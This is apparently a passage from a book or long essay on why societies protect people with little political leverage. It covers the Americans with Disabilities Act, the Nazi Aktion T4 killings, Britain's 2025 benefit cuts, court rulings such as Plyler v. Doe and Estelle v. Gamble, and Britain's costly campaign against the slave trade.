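Several politicians who led the effort had personal reasons to care. Senator Lowell Weicker, who first introduced the bill in 1988, had a son with Down's syndrome. Tony Coelho, its sponsor in the House, had epilepsy, and Senator Tom Harkin had a deaf brother. Senator Edward Kennedy had a son who had lost a leg to cancer and a sister, Rosemary, with an intellectual disability. She spent most of her adult life in an institution and could do nothing for his career. When Harkin took over the bill in 1989, an aide warned him of the political risk,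 and he replied, "I didn't get elected to get re-elected." He had to seek re-election the next year in Iowa, where no Democratic senator had ever won a second term.

Young relies partly on interviews with people who worked on the bill and had some reason to remember it as an act of principle. There is also no comparison with politicians who had disabled relatives and did nothing. Tens of millions of Americans were disabled, so many members of Congress must have had a disabled relative. The research on legislators with daughters gives reason not to assume that family ties change how politicians vote. Family ties may have more effect on who spends years on a bill that others are merely willing to support.

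The two histories disagree about how much leverage disabled voters had. In 1989 Scotch wrote that politicians did not have to take a "disabled vote" into account, whereas older people's organisations had made Social Security almost untouchable. Young cites a poll from just before the 1988 election suggesting that disabled voters were a deciding factor in George Bush's victory. That is hard to believe, since Bush won by about seven million votes, but he had courted disabled voters and promised them a civil rights law.

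The bill's opponents and other interests had leverage. Its sponsors dropped health insurance from the bill, partly because insurance was a major industry in Weicker's state, Connecticut. Harkin and Kennedy also gave up an early plan to impose strict access standards immediately, and accepted more flexible standards that would take effect more slowly.

Supporters of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) pointed out that it would help disabled people to work. In a 1986 survey, 67% of disabled people aged 16 to 64 had no job, and 66% of that group wanted one. But the law also helped people who would never work. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that the ADA bars states from keeping disabled people in institutions when the states could reasonably support them in the community. The case concerned two women in Georgia with intellectual disabilities and mental illness.

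### Aktion T4

Officials in Nazi Germany decided that people like these were not worth keeping alive. The lawyer Karl Binding and the psychiatrist Alfred Hoche had already published a book in 1920 in favour of killing "incurable" patients, whom they regarded as human ballast (*Mentally ill citizens as victims of violation of physical integrity and extermination*). In August 1939 the interior ministry ordered midwives and doctors to report disabled children up to the age of three. In a letter dated 1 September, Hitler told his doctor Karl Brandt and the party official Philipp Bouhler to organise the killing of severely disabled people. *Historic review* describes both orders. The programme for adults later became known as Aktion T4, after its Berlin address, Tiergartenstrasse 4.

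By August 1941, T4 staff had gassed about 70,000 people at six killing centres. Historians estimate that the Nazi regime killed around 200,000 disabled and mentally ill people by all methods in Germany and Austria, and 250,000 to 300,000 including the occupied countries.

Doctors chose the victims from forms, usually without seeing the patients. The form asked what work the patient did and whether anyone visited regularly. Gerrit Hohendorf, Maike Rotzoll and other German researchers later compared the files of victims and survivors and found that patients who did useful work were much more likely to live.

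Some people who wanted to help disabled children accepted the same standard. The Viennese paediatrician Hans Asperger asked for resources for his patients on the grounds that treatment would make them useful to the state. *Hans Asperger, National Socialism, and “race hygiene” in Nazi-era Vienna* finds no sign that he used this argument only as a tactic. He also referred two severely disabled girls to a clinic where staff were killing children, and both died there. PARC's lawyers also appealed to usefulness, but they claimed the same right for children who would never be self-sufficient, whom an argument based only on usefulness would not protect.

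The selection of victims fits the dependence thesis uncomfortably well, but the decision to kill them fits it less well. The Nazi regime wanted hospital beds for wounded soldiers, and T4's statisticians calculated how much food and money the killings would save. But other governments at war had just as little use for such patients and did not set up gas chambers for them. The Nazi government differed in its ideology, which classed these patients as a burden.

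T4 officials tried to hide the killings from relatives by sending false death certificates, but they made mistakes, such as reporting a death from appendicitis when the patient had lost his appendix years before. Families talked to each other, and people living near the killing centres saw the buses and the smoke. In December 1940 public unrest around Grafeneck, in south-west Germany, led Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, to recommend closing the centre there. Its staff moved to Hadamar and continued the killing. Relatives did not always protect disabled family members. *Euthanasia and assisted suicide* describes how the children's programme grew partly out of a father's request to Hitler to have his severely disabled son killed.

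On 3 August 1941 Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, denounced the killings from the pulpit as murder. He appealed to his congregation's religious beliefs and to their own need for protection, warning that if the state could kill unproductive people, they would not be safe once they were old or infirm, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. Copies of the sermon spread across Germany. Some Nazi officials wanted to hang him, but Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, feared that the regime would then lose the support of Münster and all of Westphalia for the rest of the war. The bishop had leverage because the government needed Catholic soldiers and workers. Clergy with less standing lacked this protection, and in 1943 the regime beheaded three Catholic priests in Lübeck who had circulated his sermons, along with a Lutheran pastor.

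Hitler ordered a halt to the gassing on 24 August 1941. Historians disagree about how much the protests influenced his decision. The programme had roughly reached its original target, and many of its staff soon went to run death camps in occupied Poland. But the timing and Goebbels's worries make it likely that public anger played some part.

The halt saved fewer people than it seemed to. The killing of children never stopped. *Can Psychiatry be Misused Again?* reports that from 1942 staff in ordinary psychiatric hospitals killed adult patients with lethal injections and starvation diets. These deaths were easier to pass off as wartime illness, so relatives had less to protest against. Historians' totals imply that more patients died after the halt than before it.

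The regime needed the loyalty of relatives and the church, so once they discovered what it was doing, they could make it change its methods, though they could not make it value the patients. Patients without visitors had even less protection, and those in occupied Poland and the Soviet Union had almost none. SS units shot or gassed thousands of patients there, often with little attempt at secrecy, because the regime did not need their families' loyalty.

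### Britain's benefit cuts in 2025

Disputes about disability in democracies are mostly about how much support people should get and who should qualify. In 2025 Britain's Labour government tried to cut £5 billion a year from sickness and disability benefits by 2030. About £4.1 billion would have come from the personal independence payment (PIP), which helps 3.7 million people with the extra costs of a disability, whether or not they work (The Independent's *PIP review lead gives update on planned changes after Labour U-turn*). More than 100 Labour MPs threatened to vote against the plan. Ministers first promised to spare existing claimants, then abandoned the PIP changes during a debate on the bill.

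The House of Commons passed what remained of the benefits bill by 336 votes to 242 on 9 July. The BBC's *Government's watered-down benefits bill clears Commons* reported that the concessions had almost wiped out the savings. The bill still cut the health element of universal credit, an extra payment for people on low incomes whose health limits their ability to work. New claimants from April 2026 would get little more than half the old rate (Benefits and Work's *Latest on UC and PIP bill as Labour gets through third reading*). Citizens Advice's *Not so Universal* estimated that 730,000 people would lose an average of £3,000 a year.

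Stephen Timms, the disability minister, called the retreat democracy at work, because people had complained to their MPs and the MPs had changed the policy. There were 3.7 million claimants, many with relatives who vote, so the rebels had good electoral reasons to listen. Some also took a personal risk. Rachael Maskell led an attempt to protect people whose illnesses come and go, and 47 Labour MPs backed her. A week later the party suspended her and three other rebels.

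The final law distinguishes between claimants in two ways, and leverage explains only one of them well. Existing claimants keep the old rate of the health element, while most future claimants get a lower one. People who already receive a benefit know what they stand to lose and can write to their MPs. A woman who will develop multiple sclerosis in 2028 does not know she has anything to protest about. Many people also think it is worse to take away income that someone relies on than to refuse it to a newcomer. The insurance motive explains this difference poorly, because any voter could become a future claimant. If voters were mainly protecting themselves, they should have fought hardest against the cuts for future claimants, which survived.

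The law also keeps the higher rate for new claimants who are terminally ill or who meet strict criteria for severe lifelong conditions. Ministers added protection for them as one of their concessions to the rebels (Benefits and Work's *Many PIP and UC amendments tabled by both sides*). A minister told the House of Lords that people with severe, lifelong conditions would never have to be reassessed, and spoke of the "dignity and security they deserve" (Parallel Parliament's *Second Reading (and remaining stages)* (2025)). These claimants are among the least able to campaign and the least likely to work again. A widely shared belief that the most disabled people have the strongest claim to help explains the exemption better than leverage does, though their families may have had some influence and exempting a fairly small group is cheap.

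The government showed the same preference again in autumn 2026, when Timms completed a review of PIP. It immediately accepted two recommendations, fewer reassessments for people with lifelong conditions and a faster route for those with severe ones, according to FE News' *Government accepts fast track and fewer PIP reviews*. It put off decisions about most other claimants. LBC's *Process for claiming disability benefit is too 'complex' and 'dehumanising'* reports a forecast that PIP spending will rise from £32.1 billion in 2026–27 to £41.5 billion in 2030–31, so ministers will have reason to try again to cut what these other claimants receive.

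## Minorities, prisoners and non-citizens: law and legitimacy

Children and disabled people usually have relatives who vote, and most of the public wishes them well. Prisoners and people living in a country illegally often lack both advantages. Yet American federal courts have ordered states to treat sick prisoners and to teach the children of undocumented immigrants, and the states have mostly obeyed. Elected politicians choose the judges, fund the courts and could take away many of the courts' powers. It is puzzling that they tolerate rulings that make states spend voters' money on people who can neither reward nor punish politicians.

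### Discrete and insular minorities

The best-known argument for such rulings comes from the fourth footnote of *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). The US Supreme Court had recently stopped striking down economic regulation, and in this routine case it upheld a federal ban on shipping skimmed milk with added vegetable fat between states. But in the footnote, Justice Harlan Fiske Stone asked whether judges should examine some other laws more closely, including those that restrict voting or political speech. He also asked whether "prejudice against discrete and insular minorities" might stop ordinary politics from protecting them. A discrete group is easy to tell apart from everyone else, and the members of an insular group mix mostly with each other.

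Strauss (2010), in *Is Carolene Products Obsolete?*, describes a theory in which judges correct defects in the democratic process and otherwise leave important decisions to elected politicians. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, explains the theory's appeal with an example. Suppose a state bars Black people from voting and its all-white legislature then passes segregation laws. Judges who strike down these laws can argue that a legislature chosen by everyone would never have passed them, so they need not claim that their own values are better than the voters'.

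The legal scholar John Hart Ely developed the footnote into a general theory in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He compared judges to referees, who step in when one side breaks the rules, not when the wrong side is winning. He thought judges should act when people in power change the rules to stay there, or when a hostile majority denies a minority the consideration it gives everyone else. Ely also saw that a rule of equal treatment can protect people who have no vote. If a town must charge visiting traders the same tax as local ones, local traders will vote to keep their own tax low, which keeps it low for the visitors too. The rule gives outsiders indirect leverage by tying their treatment to that of people politicians have to please.

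Ackerman thinks the footnote picks out the wrong groups. Members of an insular group meet at the same churches and workplaces, pass on news quickly and can shame anyone who leaves the campaigning to others. Once they can vote and organise freely, they are often better at politics than poor people, who are scattered and hard to organise. Prisoners and non-citizens usually can't vote, so this criticism applies less to them.

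Ackerman also points out that the theory depends on what a group would have won in a fair political bargain. A group that makes up 12% of voters could expect to win quite often. In his example, Jehovah's Witnesses make up 0.5% of a constituency and could expect much less, and a group of 0.01% could expect almost nothing. A judge who is only correcting unfair bargaining therefore has little reason to help a tiny group, and still less to help a person who could not bargain at all, such as a man with a severe intellectual disability. The footnote gives courts a reason to restore leverage that others unfairly took from people, but protecting people who would have none even in a fair system requires a belief that they have rights anyway.

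### Courts as insurance for politicians

Ely's theory is about what judges ought to do, and it doesn't explain why politicians obey them. One explanation is *political insurance*: parties that expect to lose office one day want courts that will protect the losers.

In 1994 the legal scholar J. Mark Ramseyer compared Japan with the United States and argued that parties are more likely to leave courts independent when they expect to lose some elections. Japan's Liberal Democratic Party governed without a break from 1955 to 1993, and Ramseyer argued that judges who ruled against it on sensitive questions got worse postings. American parties, which regularly lost elections, left federal judges alone. In *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003), a study of Taiwan, South Korea and Mongolia, Tom Ginsburg similarly concluded that constitutional courts tended to be stronger where no party could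 be sure of winning the elections that followed authoritarian rule.

A formal model by Stephenson (2003), in *When the Devil Turns …*, identifies the conditions under which competing parties will support independent courts. A simple example, with invented numbers, shows why each condition matters. Suppose that a governing party could gain 10 in each term by ignoring the courts, perhaps by closing hostile newspapers, and that a party out of office loses 30 when its rival does this. If both parties obey the courts, neither gains nor loses anything. If one party ignores them, the other will do the same when its turn comes, and the courts never recover. For a party with a chance *q* of holding office in any future term, working courts are worth

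30(1 − *q*) − 10*q* = 30 − 40*q*

in each of those terms.

The courts benefit a party only if it is likely enough to lose power. A party with an even chance of winning each election values them at 10 a term. That value falls to zero when its chance of winning is 75%, and to −6 when it is 90%.

Parties must also care about the future, because the party in office gives up 10 now by obeying the courts and gets protection only later. If it values each term at 90% of the one before, protection worth 10 in every later term is worth 90 today, so it obeys. At 40%, the same protection is worth less than 7, and the party does better to ignore the courts.

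Parties must also be risk-averse. In the example, this means that losing without protection hurts them more than unchecked power helps them. If the loss were 10 instead of 30, a party with even odds of winning would gain nothing from courts.

Finally, the judges have to be moderate. If they blocked so much of the government's programme that the government lost 40 a term by obeying them, a party with even odds would give up 20 a term on average to save 15. Stephenson reports that a preliminary test on real data supports the model.

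Prisoners benefit even if no politician cares about them, because a court independent enough to protect the opposition is also independent enough to protect prisoners, and because constitutions often give rights to any "person", not only to members of political parties. But the same account predicts that this protection will be fragile. A judge who rules too often for people whom voters dislike makes independent courts less worthwhile to both parties. The parties can also agree to weaken the courts' protection for prisoners alone, since few politicians expect to go to prison.

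### Why other people obey

A second explanation is that governments obey courts to preserve their legitimacy. A government would need an enormous police force if nobody paid taxes or followed the law willingly. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that those who thought the authorities had a right to be obeyed reported breaking fewer laws. This belief depended more on whether the police and courts had treated them fairly than on whether they had got what they wanted.

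If a government openly lets its officials beat prisoners or ignore court orders, other people may conclude that the law will not protect them either. The historian E. P. Thompson made the related argument in *Whigs and Hunters* (1975) that the law in eighteenth-century England served landowners' interests, but could lead other people to accept landowners' power only if it sometimes restrained landowners too.

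Voters may also find independent courts useful. Stephenson's *Court of Public Opinion* (2003) models voters who know less about policy than the government does. Under some conditions, these voters force the government to give up power to judges.

Legitimacy protects an unpopular group only if other people find out how the government treats it and object. Irish officials lost little legitimacy over the industrial schools as long as the public trusted the religious orders that ran them. A government can even gain support by mistreating people whom most voters hate. The legitimacy explanation therefore depends on a norm that even these people deserve fair treatment.

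In both explanations, the governing party still depends on someone other than the prisoner or the immigrant. It depends on its rivals' future restraint in the insurance account and on an audience's willing obedience in the legitimacy account. A government with no rivals and no need for willing obedience would have neither reason to obey a court.

### Undocumented children in American schools

In 1975 Texas stopped paying for the schooling of undocumented children and allowed school districts to turn them away. Rosario and Jose Robles had lived in Tyler for five years. Jose worked in a pipe factory, and they owned their home and paid taxes that helped fund the schools. *Can Undocumented Children Go to Public School for Free?* (Ansari and John, 2026), an American Civil Liberties Union article, reports that the school asked for $1,000 a year for each of their five children.

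The Robleses and other families sued with the help of the Mexican American Legal Defense and Educational Fund. They had so little leverage that going to court was dangerous, and some came to the first hearing with their belongings packed in case officials deported them.

The families won *Plyler v. Doe* (1982) in the US Supreme Court by five votes to four. All nine justices accepted that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection covers people in the country illegally, but they disagreed about what it required. In the 1970s the Court had used the reasoning of the Carolene footnote to protect lawful immigrants. In *Plyler* it declined to give undocumented adults the same special status, because most had chosen to break the law. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, emphasised that the children had made no such choice. He also argued that many would stay for life, and that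 Texas would be creating a class of people who could not read. The four dissenters thought it senseless to keep children out of school but did not believe judges had the power to prevent it.

Brennan's second argument is that educated residents are worth more to Texas than illiterate ones. But Texas had considered its own interests and decided not to pay. His argument about innocence would apply just as well to a child who would never earn anything.

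Later attempts to reverse the ruling show what difference it made. In 1994 Californians voted by a wide margin for Proposition 187, which would have denied undocumented immigrants most state services, including schooling. They had a financial reason. The Urban Institute, a research organisation, estimated that schooling, emergency medical care and imprisonment for these immigrants cost close to $2 billion a year, against the $732 million they paid the state in tax. The courts blocked the measure, and *Heritage Foundation Targets Undocumented Students' Access to Free Education* (Najarro, 2026) reports that they also blocked a 2011 Alabama law.

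The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published a model law in February 2026 that states could use to bring *Plyler* back to the Supreme Court. Education Week's *Are Undocumented Students' Educational Rights Safe After the Midterms?* (2026) counts at least five states where legislators tried and failed to challenge the ruling after Donald Trump's re-election, and at least four that wrote protections into state law. Ohio and New Jersey still had active proposals in late November. In Texas, a Republican legislator has filed a bill to charge undocumented pupils the average that the state and local district spend per child. The bill is unlikely to pass a House that Democrats are about to lead, according to FOX 4's *Texas bill would charge undocumented students tuition for public schools*.

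The ruling may have lasted partly because most people agree with it. *Most Americans Broadly Support Public Education for the Undocumented* (McCorkle, Romero and Murillo) reports an April 2026 survey in which 75.5% of Americans, including 57.5% of Republicans, thought all children should have a right to public education, whatever their immigration status. Legitimacy and widely held norms explain this support better than the children's leverage does. But California's vote shows that a majority can turn against these children during a recession, and the ruling protected them when that happened.

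The children can keep the right and still lose its benefit. Texas schools lost at least 14,200 immigrant pupils, including some who were in the country legally, in a year of increased deportation efforts, Menchaca (2026) reports in *Texas lost at least 14,200 immigrant students last year*. *Plyler* guarantees a place in school, but it doesn't stop the government from deporting a pupil's parents or frightening them into keeping her at home.

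### Immigrants whom governments did not want

European governments stopped recruiting foreign workers around 1973, but immigration continued as workers brought over their wives and children. In West Germany the number of foreign workers fell from about 2.6 million to 2.1 million between 1973 and 1980, while the number of foreign residents rose from just under 4 million to 4.45 million. The country now needed fewer foreign workers but was letting more foreigners live there. *Why Liberal States Accept Unwanted Immigration* (Joppke 1998) argues that states like Germany had the power to keep these people out, but their own laws, politics and moral commitments stopped them from using it. Joppke contrasts them with the oil states of the Middle East, which keep out or deport unwanted immigrants very efficiently.

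In the United States, immigrants had powerful allies. Farmers wanted cheap labour, and Hispanic and civil rights organisations feared discrimination. In 1986 Congress passed a law meant to control illegal immigration, but under pressure from these groups it gave legal status to about three million people and made the penalties for employers easy to avoid. Immigrants had ordinary indirect leverage through these allies, which fits the dependence thesis well.

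German courts did more for immigrants. The foreigners' law of 1965 gave immigrants almost no rights, but the constitution of 1949 protects the dignity of every individual, citizen or not. In 1978 the Constitutional Court ruled in favour of an Indian man who had lived in the country since 1961. The judges held that officials had renewed his residence permit so often that he was entitled to rely on further renewals. In 1987 the court accepted a one-year waiting period before some foreign spouses could join their partners, but struck down a three-year one as destructive to young marriages.

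Joppke also finds that politicians felt a moral obligation to workers whom Germany had invited. In the early 1980s an interior minister said that the country had obligations to them even if they no longer had jobs. This almost directly contradicts the dependence thesis, although a politician may have other reasons to say it.

In Britain, which has no constitutional court, Parliament could withdraw a promise to immigrants by a simple majority. A 1971 act promised Commonwealth men who had already settled in Britain that their wives and children could join them. In 1985 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that British immigration rules discriminated against women, because men could bring in a spouse more easily. The government responded by tightening the rules for men. The promise stood in the way, so Parliament repealed it in 1988.

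The comparison suggests that constitutional courts can protect people whom a government would rather keep out, but the two countries differed in other ways. Germany had invited its immigrants, while Britain had merely tolerated them, and German politicians were very conscious of the Nazi past. Joppke treats these moral differences as separate causes, so the cases don't show how much the courts achieved alone.

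Other democracies did restrict settlement more effectively. *When Can Liberal States Avoid Unwanted Immigration* compares Germany with Switzerland and finds that differences in their recruitment systems affected how likely guest workers were to settle. It disputes the view that liberal states are too constrained to control immigration. Joppke (2021) has since written that accounts of increasingly liberal immigration policy need to include the rise of a new nationalism.

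### Medical care in prison

American prisoners have even less public sympathy than immigrants' children. In November 1973 a bale of cotton fell on J. W. Gamble, a Texas prisoner, while he was unloading a truck on a prison work assignment. He later sued over his medical treatment, writing the complaint by hand. In *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that "deliberate indifference" to a prisoner's serious medical needs violates the Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Justice Thurgood Marshall reasoned that a prisoner has to rely on the prison for treatment because he can't go to a doctor himself.

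His reasoning reverses the strict version of the dependence thesis, because the prisoner's lack of power creates the state's duty. Gamble himself lost because prison medical staff had seen him 17 times in three months, and the Court held that poor treatment was not the same as indifference. In 1994 it added that officials are liable only if they knew of a serious risk and disregarded it.

Even this limited right has cost states a lot of money. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated that states spent $8.1 billion on prison health care in the 2015 financial year. A Justice Department study found that the death rate in state prisons from 2001 to 2004 was 19% lower than among other Americans of similar age, sex and race. Prison also keeps people away from cars, guns and many drugs, so medical care probably explains only part of the difference.

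The right has not prevented terrible neglect. A federal court found that by the mid-2000s about one prisoner a week was dying needlessly in California's prisons, which held nearly twice as many people as they were built for. In *Brown v. Plata* (2011), the Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order to reduce overcrowding, and California complied over the following years.

Prisoners do have some leverage, because they can riot. In 1971 they took over Attica prison in New York and demanded better medical care, among other things. The uprising ended with 43 people dead, most of whom were shot by the police and guards who retook the prison. Fear of another Attica gave officials a reason to improve conditions, and so did the risk of infectious diseases spreading from prisons to everyone else. A prisoner with cancer cannot infect anyone and is in no condition to riot, but he has the same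 right to treatment.

Politicians eventually weakened the courts' protection for prisoners alone, as the insurance account would predict. The Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996 left *Estelle* in force but made it harder to use. It requires prisoners to complete the prison's own complaints process before they sue, and it limits what their lawyers can earn. The legal scholar Margo Schlanger found that prisoners' federal lawsuits fell by 43% between 1995 and 2001, although the number of incarcerated people rose by 23%.

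### When courts fail

Gerald Rosenberg, a political scientist, argues in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that courts can rarely bring about major social change without help from politicians. Courts have no budget and no police force, and politicians can punish them. His main example is school segregation, which the Supreme Court declared unconstitutional in 1954. Ten years later only about 1.2% of Black children in the southern states went to school with white children. Congress then passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which threatened to cut off federal money to segregated schools, and in 1965 it greatly increased the amount they stood to lose. By 1972–73 the figure was over 90%.

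The legal historian Michael Klarman argues in *From Jim Crow to Civil Rights* (2004) that judges usually share the assumptions of their time and seldom get far ahead of national opinion. *Legislative sanctions and the strategic environment of judicial review* (2003) similarly describes judges' independence as depending on how much of it elected officials will tolerate.

*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) is the most serious failure. During the Second World War the US government forced about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, from their homes on the West Coast into camps. They were the kind of discrete and insular minority that Stone, by then chief justice, had described six years earlier. The Court wrote that judges should treat laws against a single race with great suspicion, but it upheld the removal order by six votes to three, with Stone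 in the majority.

Hawaii gives even more reason to doubt that law protects minorities. It was closer to Japan than California was, and the Japanese navy had already attacked it. People of Japanese descent were more than a third of its population, and its economy could hardly have run without them. The authorities interned fewer than 2,000 of them. Martial law gave the army other ways to control people, but the need for their labour seems to have protected them much better than the Constitution protected people of Japanese descent in California. This strongly supports the marginal version of the dependence thesis.

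The objection is right that courts need political support, but that support can come from people who gain nothing from the ruling, so it doesn't follow that courts protect only people with leverage. Rosenberg's main examples are also attempts to change a whole society against organised resistance. *Plyler* required much less of officials, who only had to let children into schools that already existed. Prison cases did meet resistance, and the prisoners had few political allies. Federal judges still found unconstitutional conditions in most states' prison systems, and many prisons improved after the judges intervened.

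Courts can also make it harder for a hostile majority to exclude people. Before 1982, a majority of Texas legislators could exclude undocumented children from school. Since then, anyone who wants to exclude them has had to persuade five Supreme Court justices or amend the Constitution. That may yet happen, but undocumented children have been able to go to school for more than forty years in the meantime. Britain's promise to immigrant families lasted only 17 years, because a simple majority could repeal it. Law therefore seems to protect people without leverage best when removing the protection takes a long time and broad agreement. It protects them least in a panic such as that of 1942, when politicians and judges share the public's fear.

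Even in calmer times, a government can defy a court that has nothing to threaten it with. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on voting by convicted prisoners was unlawful. Both main British parties disliked the ruling, and in 2011 the House of Commons voted by 234 to 22 to keep the ban. In 2017 the government offered to let prisoners vote while on temporary release. The other European governments accepted this in 2018, and nearly all of Britain's convicted prisoners still cannot vote.

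## Altruism, norms and ideology: service at a cost to the giver

Etta Wheeler gained nothing by rescuing Mary Ellen Wilson, and the congressional staff who wrote Section 504 did not need disabled people's votes. People like them may act out of altruism, a norm or an ideology. These motives often occur together, but they should have different effects when circumstances change. An altruist would help even in secret, because the other person still benefits. Someone who follows a norm to avoid disapproval would help less when nobody is watching. Ideology affects who people think is entitled to help, so a change in beliefs would change who gets it.

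Suppose that help is worth *B* to a stranger and costs the giver *C*. The giver values each unit of the stranger's welfare as much as *a* units of her own. If she refuses, there is a chance *w* that others will find out, and their disapproval will cost her *d*. She helps if

*aB* + *wd* > *C*

If *B* is 100, *a* is 0.1 and *d* is 15, she will accept a cost of up to 25 when others are certain to find out, and up to 10 when nobody can. She will therefore help at a cost of 8 in either case, but at a cost of 20 only if others will know. Ideology can change both *a* and *d*. If she and her neighbours come to believe that the stranger caused his own problems, *a* might fall to 0.02 and *d* to zero, and she would accept a cost of no more than 2.

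Even someone who cares about others may refuse to help when she would have to give up too much. People should therefore help less as the sacrifice grows, whatever their motive. This is also true of people who say they care but will give up nothing. A drop in help as the sacrifice grows doesn't prove that the concern was insincere, but people who keep helping when the sacrifice is large are clearly doing more than talking.

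In an experiment that Jason Dana, Daylian Cain and Robyn Dawes published in 2006, participants could divide $10 with a stranger, or take $9 and leave without the stranger ever hearing about the game. Staying was better both for an altruist, who could keep $9 and give the stranger $1, and for a selfish person, who could keep all $10. About a third still left, but hardly anyone did when the stranger would never know that a gift was possible. The people who left seem to have paid a dollar to avoid disappointing the stranger's expectations, which looks more like following a norm than caring about the stranger.

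Secrecy doesn't separate the motives perfectly. People can feel guilty about breaking a norm even when nobody saw them do it, and religious believers may think God always sees them.

### Britain's campaign against the slave trade

In 1807 Parliament banned the British slave trade, and in 1833 it passed a law to free the slaves in Britain's West Indian colonies. The Royal Navy also spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave ships, until Cuba banned slave imports in 1867. Britain had a lot to lose, since its ships carried 52% of the people transported across the Atlantic as slaves between 1791 and 1805, and its colonies grew more than half of the world's sugar.

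*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) calls Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade the most expensive international moral effort in modern history. It estimates that the campaign cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income every year for sixty years. The estimate combines the government's costs, the trade that British businesses lost and the higher price that consumers paid for sugar.

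| Source of loss, 1808–67 | Average share of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval patrols, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| The slave trade, including supplies for slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lost exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Lost exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Shipping of sugar | 0.23% |
| Higher sugar prices in Britain | 0.24% |
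| Total given | 1.78% |

The entries add up to 1.95%, not 1.78%. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with the entry for supplies to slave traders. A more serious problem is that most of the total is lost trade. A merchant who stopped selling cloth to slavers could sell some of it elsewhere, so Britain probably lost less income than trade. The money that the government spent or failed to collect comes to only 0.22%.

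Even so, Britain sacrificed a lot for the campaign. About 5,000 British people died in it, mostly of disease. It led to a war scare with the United States in 1841 and a short undeclared war against Brazil in 1850. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, more than 5% of a year's national income, and the slaves received none of it.

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the campaigners succeeded because slavery in the colonies had stopped being useful to British capitalism. In his account, the West Indian sugar economy had been declining since American independence, and British industry wanted free trade and cheaper sugar from elsewhere. This is close to the dependence thesis, except that the slave owners were the group losing its usefulness.

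Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain had abolished the slave trade while it was still valuable. The British West Indies' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21% between 1803 and 1807. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar production in these colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while production in competing slave economies more than tripled. Kaufmann and Pape consider Williams's claim that the decline began before abolition discredited. Some later historians, including David Ryden, have defended part of it by pointing out that planters were producing too much sugar by 1807 and that prices had fallen. That may explain why the planters had trouble defending themselves, but it's a poor explanation for sixty years of patrols, since a temporary glut gives a country no reason to chase other countries' slave ships.

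### Religious campaigners and their votes

Most Britons thought slavery was wrong by the mid-eighteenth century, but there was no significant campaign against it before the 1780s. Its organisers were mainly Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England. They believed Africans were God's children and capable of salvation. Kaufmann and Pape argue that this belief alone wouldn't have persuaded them to make such large sacrifices. Many Dissenters also believed God would punish England for slavery, and Britain's loss of its American colonies in 1783 looked like the beginning of that punishment.

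The Dissenters also connected slavery with injustice at home. They had to pay tithes to the Church of England and could not attend the universities. The Church also owned two slave plantations in Barbados. Abolition was therefore part of a wider fight against bishops and aristocrats. Few of the campaigners respected African cultures, and many wanted to turn freed slaves into pious Christians and obedient workers.

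Ideology therefore describes the abolitionists' motives better than pure altruism does. Fear of divine punishment is a selfish motive, but only people with certain religious beliefs have it. Some supporters of abolition, though, accepted a loss to help people they would never meet. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned Parliament to end the slave trade even though they expected to lose exports to Africa. Ideology also limited whom people helped. Working-class radicals complained that middle-class abolitionists cared more about slaves in the Caribbean than about exploited workers in England.

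The campaigners still had to persuade Parliament. In the 1790s only about thirty members of the House of Commons were firmly committed to abolition on religious grounds, and few Dissenters could vote. But the campaigners could organise, and in 1791–92 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with about 390,000 signatures, equivalent to almost a fifth of adult men. Conservative politicians feared unrest but didn't want to give more people the vote, and abolishing the slave trade was an easier way to show that they were listening. Kaufmann and Pape call this kind of alliance between campaigners and politicians a "saintly logroll". In ordinary logrolling, politicians trade support on different issues, but the abolitionists would not compromise on slavery and had little else to trade, because they disagreed among themselves about most other things.

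The Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men, and Dissenters became about 21% of the electorate. In national elections between 1835 and 1857, the two main parties' vote shares differed by only 4 to 16 percentage points, so a government that abandoned the campaign risked losing the next election.

Slaves in British colonies had some leverage, because they could revolt. An uprising in Jamaica in 1831 helped turn the British public against the planters, whose militias killed hundreds of Black people and burned churches. The people the navy rescued on the way to Brazil or Cuba had much less leverage. They didn't live in British territory or work for British owners, and their revolts would not have harmed Britain. The patrols are therefore better evidence against the dependence thesis than emancipation is.

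Some members of Parliament tried to end the patrols, most seriously in 1850. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by Gwee and Tan on how members voted, which found that they supported the patrols mainly for ideological reasons. Politicians' own opposition to slavery is hard to separate from their need for Dissenter votes, because a district with many abolitionists was likely to elect an abolitionist.

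Support for Britain's antislavery policy had limits, and Parliament eventually gave up the most expensive part. Until 1846, Britain taxed sugar from countries with slavery more heavily than sugar from its own colonies. This cost British consumers more than £5 million a year, roughly 1% of national income. A Whig government lost office in 1841 when it tried to equalise the duties. Parliament equalised them in 1846, amid a popular movement for free trade, and imports of slaves into Brazil and Cuba increased. Four years later, it voted to keep the naval patrols against the slave trade, which cost the government far less than the duties had cost consumers.

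The dependence thesis explains why governments listened to the Dissenters, whose votes they needed, but not why the Dissenters used those votes to try to free people they didn't depend on.

### Who people think deserves help

The abolitionists had to convince the public that slaves deserved help. Voters also judge whether people who claim benefits deserve them. In 2000 the Dutch sociologist Wim van Oorschot identified five criteria that people use to decide this, which researchers now call CARIN, after their initials. The table applies them to someone who has lost their job to a machine.

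| Criterion | What people want to know | A worker replaced by a machine |
|---|---|---|
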